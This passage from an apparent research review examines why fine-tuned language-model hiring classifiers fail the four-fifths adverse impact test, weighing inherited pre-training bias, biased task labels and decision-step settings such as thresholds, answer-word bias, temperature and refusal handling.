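If models inherit the disparity, they should repeat the discrimination in their training text, as older models sometimes did. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call a candidate for a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a Black-coded or White-coded name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-coded names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 12 models released from July 2024 onwards significantly favoured White-coded names, and nine of them significantly favoured Black-coded ones, though two of those nine results are not significant after correction for multiple tests. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, and most later models favoured women.

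Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in alignment. Wang and colleagues' matched pairs support this, but Gao and colleagues tested no pre-trained models and only one model from the older generation.

Gao and colleagues publish overall callback rates and gaps. The AIRs in the table are estimated from these figures, assuming that each overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates.

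| Model and comparison | Overall callback rate | Favoured group and gap | AIR, highest rate as reference | Ratio with White or male candidates as fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 91% | White, 2.1 points | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, race | 42% | Black, 3.0 points | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | 25% | Women, 5.8 points | 0.79 | 1.26 |

GPT-3.5-turbo passes easily because it accepted nearly everyone. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment, on which such audits draw, employers called back so few people that a gap of only 3.2 percentage points gave White-coded names 50% more callbacks, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67.

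Claude 3 Haiku selected about 22% of men and 28% of women, so men fall below the four-fifths threshold. Using men as the fixed reference group would hide this failure, but the men could still bring a claim under Title VII. Karvonen and Marks also found gaps favouring Black and female candidates when they added realistic details, such as a company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. A gap of 12 points fails the threshold whenever the favoured group's selection rate is below 60%.

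No single correction will work for every model, because the favored group can differ between models. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied embedding models, which rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement, rather than generative classifiers. White women were the top group 48% of the time with one model, while White men were the top group 73% of the time with another. An analyst who assumes which group is at a disadvantage will sometimes be wrong, and adjusting a threshold to help that group could make the AIR worse.

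The direction of the disparity can change within one model, depending on the task. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favoured women for callbacks by 1.85 points. When Keita and colleagues asked the same model to estimate salaries, the male version of a résumé got $899 more on average. Across all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, average estimates were 1% to 3% higher for male versions. Part of that gap came from wording, since the male versions also contained words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. An employer who used such estimates to sort applicants into grades could disadvantage women, even with a model that favours them for interviews.

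An experiment's design can also make bias appear to run in the wrong direction. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues' *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) made six recent models choose between equally qualified candidates. All six favoured whichever candidate came first, and the main test always put the candidate from the privileged group first. When the researchers averaged over both orders, the models leaned towards the candidate from the marginalised group. Wang and colleagues randomised the order, so candidate order does not explain their results.

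The direction of the gap helps indicate why a classifier failed. If a classifier built on a recent model selects too few Black applicants, these audits make inherited hiring preferences a less likely cause and biased labels a more likely one. If it selects fewer men than its labels imply, inheritance becomes more plausible. Either cause could explain a shortfall of disabled applicants. The direction is less informative when applications contain a lot of free text, because a model that favours Black-coded names may still disfavour African American English.

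### Whether the links survive task fine-tuning

All of these hiring audits tested models that nobody had fine-tuned for the task. They show what a developer starts with, but the case for inheritance also requires that the disparity survive fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) provides slightly closer evidence. It found that biases in pre-trained models carry over when people adapt the models with prompts, and that the biases before and after remained strongly correlated when the researchers varied the solved examples in the prompt. This result may not apply to fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, unlike adding solved examples to a prompt.

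In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether small updates leave old behaviour in place. They fine-tuned two generative models that often completed sentences about gender and sexuality in toxic or stereotyped ways, training them on harmless completions. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful output, but LoRA with low ranks, which allow the smallest changes, left most of it. In separate tests on classifying reviews, lower ranks were also associated with larger accuracy gaps between majority and minority groups.

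In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech and compared results for texts aimed at different religions, races, genders and sexualities. They found that LoRA was not consistently less fair than full fine-tuning on accuracy, demographic parity or equalised odds, and that its rank made little difference.

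The studies may disagree because they fine-tuned on different tasks. Das and colleagues used fine-tuning to overwrite the biased behaviour, so an update that was too small left it visible. Ding and colleagues trained on an ordinary task, chosen so that it would not teach the model to be fair, and LoRA learned it about as well as full fine-tuning did. Their setup is closer to what an employer does. Their result counts against the idea that LoRA is especially prone to preserving bias, but it does not refute inheritance, because both methods could have left the same links in place. Ding and colleagues also used an added output layer instead of the model's own answer words, and they compared the groups targeted by the texts, whereas an AIR for hiring compares groups of people who submitted them.

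*From Global to Local* (2025), a study of models that connect images and text, cites earlier evidence that, for text classifiers, the fine-tuning data matters more than the starting model.

A direct test would be to fine-tune several generative models on the same labels, choosing models whose initial gaps differ in direction, and run the same correspondence experiment on each before and after fine-tuning. If inheritance matters, swapping the names should still change decisions after fine-tuning, and the classifiers should differ from each other in the same direction as their starting models did. If the labels matter much more, the classifiers should end up with similar AIRs whichever model they started from.

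## The view that the disparity comes from the task data

On the task-data view, a fine-tuned classifier falls below the four-fifths threshold because it has accurately learned labels that favour one group. The more closely the model matches those labels, the closer its AIR comes to theirs. Pre-training matters little on this view, because the fine-tuning examples overwrite what the model learned from it.

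### How higher accuracy lowers the ratio

The argument rests on the fact that a group's base rate and the classifier's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) together determine the group's selection rate. In a group of 1,000 applicants with a base rate of 30%, for example, 300 people have favourable labels. A classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 selects 240 of them and 70 of the other 700, or 31% of the group.

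Suppose the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and the classifier has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups.

| Classifier | TPR | FPR | Accuracy (A, B) | Selection rate (A, B) | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 65%, 67% | 45%, 39% | 0.87 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.1 | 85%, 87% | 45%, 31% | 0.69 |
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100%, 100% | 50%, 30% | 0.60 |

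Fine-tuning raises accuracy by 20 points in both groups, and equalised odds holds in every row, yet the AIR drops from a pass to a clear failure. Group A's selection rate stays at 45% because the gain in true positives equals the loss of false positives. In group B, where unfavourable labels are more common, true positives rise by 6 points and false positives fall by 14, so the selection rate falls by 8 points.

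The same identity, rearranged, gives the size of the gap:

selection rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × base rate

When both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The gap is 6 points before fine-tuning, 14 points afterwards and 20 points for the perfect classifier. With these base rates, a classifier passes only if its FPR is at least a third of its TPR. A model with a TPR of 0.8 would have to select at least 27% of the people with unfavourable labels to pass.

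If both groups have the same error rates and the TPR is higher than the FPR, the AIR also can't fall below the ratio of the base rates, which is 0.60 in this example. So it makes sense to compute the AIR of the test labels before looking at the model. If the labels pass, matching them more closely cannot by itself explain a failure. If the classifier's AIR is lower than the labels' AIR, its error rates must differ between the groups. The screening decisions that Hickman and colleagues used failed the AIR test before any training started.

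### Why labels differ between groups

A ratio of 0.60 in the labels can have different causes, including a real difference between the groups in what the label records. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of height, where a measure is not biased just because it shows that men are taller than women on average. Similarly, if fewer applicants from group B hold a licence that the job requires, an accurate classifier will select fewer of them.

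The labels can also be wrong. Suppose half the applicants in each group could do the job, but past recruiters rejected 40% of the qualified applicants from group B. The recorded base rates are again 50% and 30%, and a classifier that matches every label again has an AIR of 0.60. It selects every qualified applicant from group A but only 60% of those from group B. A developer who tests it on more of the same records will not notice this error, because the test labels contain the same mistakes and the classifier appears perfect.

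To tell these two cases apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as a separate measure of job performance. When the labels are human ratings, Booth and colleagues recommend training the raters, using a diverse panel and checking how well they agree. Agreement doesn't rule out bias, though, since raters can share a prejudice.

The distinction also affects what a developer can do. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a bank's lending decisions and separates historical bias, where groups repay at different rates because of factors such as income disparities, from measurement bias, where the recorded labels are wrong about who would repay. When the labels were mismeasured, the only tested remedies that worked were withholding group membership from the model and adjusting the decisions afterwards to equalise acceptance rates. Withholding membership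 worked because the one remaining feature was unbiased, so the model could not reproduce the group difference in the labels. Job applications and other free text are rarely free of biased features.

Unequal sampling can also cause a disparity, even when every label is right and the base rates are equal. If a dataset has 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B, the average training error depends mostly on group A, and the model may learn poorly which experience counts in group B. If both groups have a base rate of 50% and an FPR of 0.1, but the TPR is 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, the selection rates are 45% and 35%, and the AIR is 0.78.

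Finally, some words, such as the name of a women's rugby team, are proxies for group membership. They let a model apply a difference between groups to individuals even after the developer has removed names and pronouns. If a model can tell nothing about applicants except their group, and the base rates are 55% in group A and 30% in group B, its most accurate rule is to select everyone in group A and nobody in group B. This gives an AIR of 0, although the ratio in the labels is 0.55. A weak model that relies on proxies can therefore have a much lower AIR than its labels, and learning more about individuals would raise its AIR. The table above excludes this possibility by assuming equal error rates.

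### Experiments on encoder classifiers

The best-known experiments behind the task-data view used encoder classifiers and measured gaps in error rates, not AIRs. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on two tasks. The first was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography, using a dataset of more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, the researchers divided the TPR for biographies that had originally used "she" by the TPR for those that had used "he". The second task was to detect toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For this task, the researchers measured how often the model flagged harmless comments that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

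Before fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the pre-trained model's weights with random ones (which removes pre-training altogether), added noise to its word vectors, or subtracted the directions in those vectors that encode group membership. On the occupation task, none of these changes made much difference to the disparities. The version without pre-training was less accurate, at 80.4% against 86.3%, but its disparities across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary version. However strongly the researchers removed the gender directions, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography.

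The random-weights result is the best evidence for the task-data view. That model had no pre-training from which to inherit bias, so the biographies alone were enough to produce the disparities. The toxicity results are less clear. The correlation there was 0.64, and removing pre-training modestly reduced the median disparity but not the largest ones, such as that for "gay". Accuracy also fell from 94.3% to 67.4%, so the two versions were hardly comparable as classifiers.

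The identity connects the AIR to the ratio of TPRs. When false positives are rare, a group's selection rate is roughly its TPR times its base rate, so the AIR is roughly the ratio of TPRs times the ratio of base rates. For surgeons, the ratio of TPRs is about 0.77. If "surgeon" were half as common a label among women's biographies as among men's, the AIR for being classified as a surgeon would be about 0.38. Both the lower base rate among women and the classifier's poorer recognition of female surgeons would reduce the AIR.

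Steed and colleagues then used regression to compare two possible sources of the disparity, the pre-trained model and the task data. For occupations, they measured how much more readily the model paired an occupation with "she" than with "he", and the share of "she" biographies in that occupation. A 10% increase in that share went with a 6.5% increase in the TPR ratio. A 0.3 reduction in the model's pronoun gap, about what their debiasing method achieved for nurses, went with an increase of only 0.5%. The contrast was smaller for toxicity. A 10% increase in toxic mentions of a group went with a 6.3% higher FPR, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's negative associations with the group went with a 3.7% higher one.

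These are associations, and a further experiment suggests that the share of "she" biographies does not itself cause the disparity. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation did not reduce the disparity, and the disparities with and without balancing had a correlation of 0.94. Steed and colleagues suggest that the share is a proxy for the contexts in which the words appear, which resampling does not change. For example, biographies can still describe male and female surgeons differently when a dataset has equal numbers of each.

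Baksi, Singh and Joshi, three employees of the bank Wells Fargo, tested that explanation in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024). They repeated most of the experiments with BERT and also found that resampling had no effect. They then searched BERT's vocabulary for words whose vectors were close to those of "he" and "she", checked the results by hand and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. After they fine-tuned BERT on the edited text, the disparity was smaller for every occupation. They got similar results when they found the words using a gender direction in an older set of word vectors. The average score of a biography's words along that direction was enough to classify 96% of biographies correctly by gender.

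Deleting words worked less well for toxicity. In both studies, removing identity terms from the fine-tuning data reduced the disparity only when the model had no pre-training, so the title of the Wells Fargo paper is overstated. Steed and colleagues report that their pre-trained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and they think it had learned the association from how people use the word online.

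The two tasks may differ because of the text the classifier receives after training. In the toxicity task, the identity terms were missing from the fine-tuning data but still appeared in the test comments, so the model used the associations it had before fine-tuning. This fits Salman and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning does not change a weight when its feature never appears in the data. In the occupation task, Baksi and colleagues seem to have deleted the proxies from the whole dataset, including the test biographies. If so, an employer who removes proxies only from the training applications should expect less benefit than they reported.

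### How much data it takes to overwrite an inherited bias

Experiments on image models give a rough idea of when the task data, rather than pre-training, determines the disparity. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pre-trained one image network to tell men from women and others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs to recognise 11 other attributes and compared the FPRs for women and men. The gender-trained network had a larger gap than the others for four attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven. A network was more likely to inherit bias from pre-training when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and harder to see than gender.

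With enough examples, the choice of starting network stopped affecting the gaps, which converged at about 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags. Small changes to the mix of examples also narrowed the gaps. In one experiment, women made up only 20% of the people with eye bags, and the fine-tuned network's FPRs for women and men differed by 46 points. Raising women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of performance, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points with a slight loss.

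Wang and Russakovsky attribute Salman and colleagues' more pessimistic results to frozen layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the link Salman and colleagues found between gender and age also persisted when they retrained the entire network. Age may simply be harder to judge from a face than gender, which would fit Wang and Russakovsky's own finding. Their numbers don't carry over to language models, but they suggest that a few thousand applications could be enough for common cues and too few for a group with only a hundred or so applicants.

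*From Global to Local* reaches a stronger conclusion about CLIP, a family of models that connect images and text. It found no reliable correlation between the biases of CLIP models before adaptation and their biases on later tasks. It attributes this to different models converging on the same representation when developers adapt them to the same language model, which makes their earlier biases largely irrelevant. Sivakumar and colleagues worry about the lesson developers may draw from such findings, since many developers adapt models by prompting instead of fine-tuning.

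### Tests on generative models

Few experiments separate the effects of task data and pre-training in a fine-tuned generative classifier. In an early study, *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few*, Feng, Dai and colleagues (2023) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2's chat version on about 45,000 examples of decisions about credit, fraud, bankruptcy and insurance. Before measuring bias in the models, they checked the labels in three datasets for gaps by gender, age and foreign status, and found ratios near 1 except for foreign workers in a German credit dataset. They reported differences in the models' error rates, but no AIR for the fine-tuned classifier. On a card-fraud dataset with nearly even labels for women and men, GPT-4 made more errors about women, with an average gap in error rates of 0.27. Task labels can't explain that disparity, because GPT-4 had not been fine-tuned on them.

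Feng and colleagues also resampled four of their datasets until the rarer class made up a third of the examples. Developers often do this when fraud or default is rare, and it can create adverse impact in labels that had very little. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of transactions by men and women, and 3% of the men's and 7% of the women's are fraudulent. If "not fraud" is the favourable label, the AIR is 0.96. After resampling to one third fraud, about 23% of the men's transactions and 42% of the women's are fraudulent, and the AIR is 0.75. A model that learns those proportions will flag far too many transactions, and it could fail the AIR test even though the original records pass easily.

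Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to read hospital notes and state whether a patient used drugs. The untuned model often inferred drug use from a mention of alcohol. Among patients who drank but had no recorded drug use, it wrongly reported drug use for 73%, and fine-tuning cut this to 32%. But the fine-tuned model made the mistake for 37% of the men and 22% of the women. Among smokers, it did so for 43% of the men and 25% of the women.

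If "no drug use" is the favourable decision, the ratio of men's rate to women's, computed from the published error rates, is 0.81 for drinkers and 0.76 for smokers. These ratios compare only patients with the same true label, so they are not AIRs and a difference in base rates cannot explain them. The samples are small. The percentages for drinkers match 9 of 41 women and 38 of 104 men, a gap that could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap among smokers. Sakib and colleagues blame both pre-training and the way clinicians write notes, but they give no results by gender for the same model before fine-tuning, so their results don't show which contributed more.

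*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the data. It compares a language model fine-tuned on ordinary tabular records with the same model fine-tuned on those records after standard methods had reduced their bias. The second version was fairer. Since only the data changed, the data must have caused at least part of the original disparity.

Other recent experiments point the other way, though they concern instruction tuning, not training on task labels. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 to write stories about workers, without specifying the workers' gender. After the first stage of instruction tuning, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times as high as before. The researchers then searched the 2.1 million training examples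 for an explanation. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and mentions of the occupations they studied were mostly male. As with the pronoun counts in the biographies, simple frequencies in the training data did not reliably predict the effect of changing or adding data.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) ran something close to a direct test of this view. It swapped the instruction-tuning datasets of two model families, OLMo and T5, and checked whether each model's biases followed its pre-training or its new data. They followed pre-training almost every time. However, the paper studied cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors of judgement, rather than differences between groups of people. A model may acquire cognitive biases differently from a rule about whom to interview, which the fine-tuning labels teach directly.

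### When the labels pass and the predictions fail

A study of video interviews is evidence against the claim that classifiers fail because they learn their labels well. Booth and colleagues recorded 511 students in mock job interviews, and at least three trained raters scored each student on hireability and six other traits. The researchers then trained a random forest, a conventional model that averages many decision trees, to predict the scores from the students' words, voices and faces. For each trait, they selected the top 10% of students by the raters' scores and again by the predictions, and computed the AIR for gender for each selection.

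| Trait | AIR from raters' scores | AIR from predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Openness | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Extraversion | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Agreeableness | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Emotional stability | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On hireability, the raters' scores selected 10% of women and 10% of men, while the predictions selected 11% of women and 8% of men. If the model had made the same errors for both genders, the ratio would have stayed at 1. The AIR was lower in the predictions than in the raters' scores for six of the seven traits and the same for the seventh. All three traits that passed on the raters' scores failed on the predictions.

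The model was not very accurate. Its hireability predictions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the raters' scores, nearly the same for women and men. The researchers had left gender out of the inputs, but features such as vocal pitch still carried information about it. The predictions covered a narrower range than the scores, about 3 to 6 on a 1-to-7 scale, which Booth and colleagues think may have magnified the difference between the groups. When a model can't distinguish individuals well, it predicts something near the average for most of them, so a small shift linked to gender has more influence on who ranks highest.

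The random forest's extra disparity counts against one version of the task-data view, in which the classifier only reproduces the disparity in its labels. It isn't evidence of bias inherited from pre-training, because a random forest has no pre-training, although some of the software that extracted the features may have been biased. The extra disparity probably came from gendered cues in the interviews, which are also part of the task data. A fine-tuned language model could likewise add disparity by relying on gendered wording, especially if it has few examples to learn from.

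The gap in hireability selection rates could easily be due to chance. The published percentages correspond to about 15 of 189 men and 36 of 317 women, and selecting four more men in place of four women would have made the rates about equal. The average scores are firmer evidence because they use the whole sample. Women's average hireability was 0.11 standard deviations higher than men's in the raters' scores and 0.37 higher in the predictions. The study computed ratios only for the top 10%, and Booth and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation at other cutoffs to see how much the result depends on that choice.

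## The view that the disparity comes from turning model outputs into decisions

On the decision-step view, a developer who finds that a fine-tuned language model has an AIR below 0.8 should first look at the code that turns the model's output into a yes or a no. That code includes a decision threshold, a pair of answer words, a randomness setting and a rule for output that makes no sense. Developers often leave these at their defaults, but any of them can move the AIR from a pass to a failure without any change to the model's weights.

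### One model, several cutoffs

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives every applicant a score. The scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, but group B's mean is 0.3 standard deviations lower than group A's. The groups overlap heavily, and a randomly chosen member of group B outscores a randomly chosen member of group A 42% of the time.

| Cutoff | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap in points | AIR |
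|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below group A's mean | 84.1% | 75.8% | 8.3 | 0.90 |
| At group A's mean | 50.0% | 38.2% | 11.8 | 0.76 |
| One standard deviation above | 15.9% | 9.7% | 6.2 | 0.61 |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.2 | 0.47 |

An employer who uses this model passes comfortably when removing the weakest applicants but fails badly when filling a few interview places. The result changes from a fail to a pass when the selection rate for group A rises above about 60%.

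The AIR keeps falling because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster farther from the mean, so the same shift of 0.3 removes a growing share of the remaining people. The gap in percentage points is widest near the middle, so a developer tracking only the demographic parity gap would think the strictest cutoff was the fairest. Scores in a real applicant pool are rarely this regular, so the ratio may not fall as smoothly.

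### Label bias in the answer words

A generative classifier that answers "Yes" or "No" has a cutoff even if nobody chose one. Its score is the log-odds of "Yes", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". Taking the more likely answer selects everyone whose log-odds are above 0.

Label bias is a model's tendency to prefer one answer word whatever the input. In the simplest case it adds a constant, b, to everyone's log-odds. The model then selects a person when

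log-odds without the bias > −b

so the bias acts as a change of cutoff. Let the scores in the table be log-odds with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in group A. A bias of +1 towards "Yes" gives the first row, with an AIR of 0.90, and a bias of −1 gives the third, with an AIR of 0.61. The constant is the same for every applicant and leaves their ranking unchanged. For a person whose probability of "Yes" would otherwise be 50%, it makes the probability 73% or 27%.

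The wording of the question can therefore decide whether the classifier passes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tended to answer "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. If a model has a bias of 1 towards "No", asking "Should this candidate go to interview?" produces the strict cutoff and an AIR of 0.61, while asking "Should we reject this candidate?" produces the lenient cutoff and an AIR of 0.90, provided the model otherwise treats the questions as opposites. However, a developer can't assume which answer a model will favour, because *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no".

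*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024), the broadest survey of label bias, tested ten models on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It measured how unevenly accuracy was spread across classes by dividing the standard deviation of each model's class accuracies by its overall accuracy. With zero or two solved examples in the prompt, this ratio was at least 0.6 for the Llama-2 models. In a balanced yes/no task with 60% overall accuracy, 0.6 would mean 96% accuracy on one answer and 24% on the other. Instruction tuning made accuracy more even across classes but often moved the average answer probabilities further from an even split, so substantial label bias remained.

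Newer models still have the problem, often in a milder form. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on questions with equal numbers of each correct answer. Judging by the published bias scores, the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time on a set of reading-comprehension questions, and its instruction-tuned version did so about 63% of the time. Subtracting a constant from each answer's log-probability removed nearly all of the bias. But a constant estimated for one prompt format worked well for another in only about 10% of cases, and the figure was the same when a constant estimated for one model was used on another. Rewriting the prompt after an audit may therefore change the cutoff, and with it the AIR.

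Replacing "Yes" and "No" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" removes only part of the bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten frontier models in 23 configurations on moral dilemmas, varying the wording, the order of the options and the labels independently. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no preference between the words, but a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever label stood for it. Huang models these biases as a shift in the point where a model changes its answer, which is mathematically the same as moving a cutoff. The shift matters most for close cases, which are common in a pool of similar applicants.

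Solved examples in the prompt can also move the cutoff. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether 200 answers to questions about videos were correct, and changed only the four examples in the prompt. With one or two examples marked "Yes", the model accepted 55% to 58% of the answers. With three, it accepted 86%. If group A's selection rate in the bell-curve example rose from 56% to 86%, the AIR would rise from 0.79 to 0.91, and the classifier would pass without making better decisions. With three "Yes" examples, the model wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7, whereas its errors with the other sets were split almost evenly between the two types. The set with three "Yes" examples also covered a different mix of questions, which may account for some of the increase.

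### Whether fine-tuning removes label bias

Most of this evidence comes from models that were not fine-tuned on the task, and fine-tuning should help. A constant in the log-odds acts like a feature that equals 1 for every applicant, so training adjusts it until the average prediction equals the share of favourable labels. With enough examples, the model's average probability of answering "Yes" should be close to that share.

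Reif and Schwartz tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on 16 examples per task. Accuracy rose and became more even across the classes but remained quite uneven, and the average answer probabilities moved further from an even split. Most employers would have far more than 16 examples, so the result probably overstates the bias left after ordinary fine-tuning.

Resampling the training data, as in the fraud example, can also add a constant to every applicant's log-odds. Suppose 20% of applicants have favourable labels, and the developer balances the training set so that half do. This multiplies the odds of a favourable label by four, so a model that learns the new proportions adds ln 4, or 1.39. An applicant with a 20% chance of a favourable label now scores 50%. More applicants are selected, which tends to raise the AIR, whereas oversampling the unfavourable class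 lowered it in the fraud example.

A constant bias doesn't change who is selected if the employer ranks applicants by score and takes a fixed number from the top, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. It also doesn't affect New York City's published ratio, because the median score shifts by the same amount. In the bell-curve example with two groups of equal size, the published ratio is 0.79 whatever the bias, but the AIR of the model's own yes-or-no answers can range from 0.61 to 0.90 across the biases considered above.

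### Taking the likeliest answer or sampling

A program that always picks the most likely answer ignores how far a probability is from 50%. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 for every case in group A and 0.45 for every case in group B. Picking the most likely answer selects all of group A and nobody from group B, for an AIR of 0. Picking answers at random according to their probabilities selects about 55% of group A and 45% of group B, for an AIR of 0.82. Reif and Schwartz use the same two percentages to warn that a slight bias in average probabilities can become a large bias in the answers.

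Most systems that sample divide the log-odds by a temperature setting before the draw. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the more likely answer. In this example the AIR is 0.82 at a temperature of 1, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.37 at 0.2, and it approaches 0 as the temperature does. A developer who lowers the temperature to get more consistent answers could therefore cause a system that passed to fail.

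Sampling can give a lower ratio than taking the likeliest answer. If the model's probability of selecting an applicant is 0.95 in group A and 0.60 in group B, taking the likeliest answer selects everyone and the AIR is 1, while sampling gives 0.63. An employer would also struggle to defend random decisions as job-related.

The difference between the methods depends on how confident the model is. When nearly all probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a random draw almost always gives the likeliest answer. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models were over-confident in this way when scores came from the probabilities of multiple-choice answers. Asking the models to state a probability as a number produced materially different scores, which matched real outcomes better but were slightly worse for telling cases apart. A cutoff of 0.5 can therefore select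 different shares of each group depending on whether the developer uses the token probabilities or asks the model to state a probability.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

The rule for refusals and other output that fits neither answer affects the AIR whenever such output is more common in one group.

In a hypothetical example with 1,000 applicants in each group, the model answers "Yes" for 490 people in group A and gives unreadable answers for 20. In group B, it answers "Yes" for 357 and gives unreadable answers for 150.

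| Treatment of unreadable answers | Group A selected | Group B selected | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as rejections | 49.0% | 35.7% | 0.73 |
| Leave them out | 50.0% | 42.0% | 0.84 |
| Send those applicants to interview | 51.0% | 50.7% | 0.99 |

The first two results are connected by a simple formula:

AIR with unreadable answers as rejections = AIR among readable answers × (group B's readable share ÷ group A's readable share)

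In this example, the ratio is 0.84 × (0.85 ÷ 0.98) = 0.73. If both groups had the same share of unreadable answers, the term in parentheses would be 1 and the choice would not affect the ratio.

The AIR measures what happened to people, so the denominator should include everyone the system assessed. If an applicant's file goes no further because the model refused to answer, the applicant has in practice been rejected. Leaving these applicants out would hide cases where the system failed them. If a recruiter reads their files instead, the calculation should include the recruiter's decisions.

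Researchers score model outputs in different ways. Ahmad and colleagues counted unreadable answers as rejections, and their conditions kept the same order when they excluded those answers as a check. Huang recorded refusals and noncommittal answers separately. Das and colleagues counted a classification as correct if the output contained the right label anywhere, so "not positive" could count as "positive". None of these studies compared groups of applicants, so they don't show how much refusal rates differ by group in hiring.

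A bias score can mislead when its denominator leaves out many of a model's answers. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) used a common bias benchmark with questions about people from different social groups and "unknown" as one of the options. The basic bias score excludes every "unknown" answer, so a model that answers "unknown" 95 times out of 100 and gives the stereotyped answer the other five times gets the maximum score of 1. For questions where "unknown" is correct, the benchmark therefore multiplies the score by the share of wrong answers, which lowers it to 0.05.

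### The dispute over LoRA

The fine-tuning method matters to the decision-step view because it can change which answer word a model prefers. Ding and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2 7B to predict the text of Yelp reviews, then asked whether each review's author could be male and, separately, whether the author could be female. After full fine-tuning, the model answered "Yes" to both questions for over 99% of 50,000 reviews. After LoRA fine-tuning, it answered "No" to both for over 99%. With a different wording of the question about men, a LoRA version answered "Yes" more often than the fully fine-tuned model, 74% of the time compared with 36%. The training text contained no yes-or-no answers, so this is a more extreme case than fine-tuning on labelled applications.

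Ding et al. (2024) and Das et al. (2024) disagree about whether LoRA makes models less fair in general, but they measured quite different things.

| | Das and colleagues, completions | Das and colleagues, reviews | Ding and colleagues, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2 7B, OPT 1.3B | GPT-2, BERT, OPT 1.3B | Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B |
| Groups | Genders and sexualities named in prompts | Positive and negative texts | People whom the texts target |
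| Measure | Share of toxic completions | Gap in accuracy | Accuracy, demographic parity and equalised odds |
| Effect of low rank | More toxicity remains | Larger gap in GPT-2, little change in OPT | Little |

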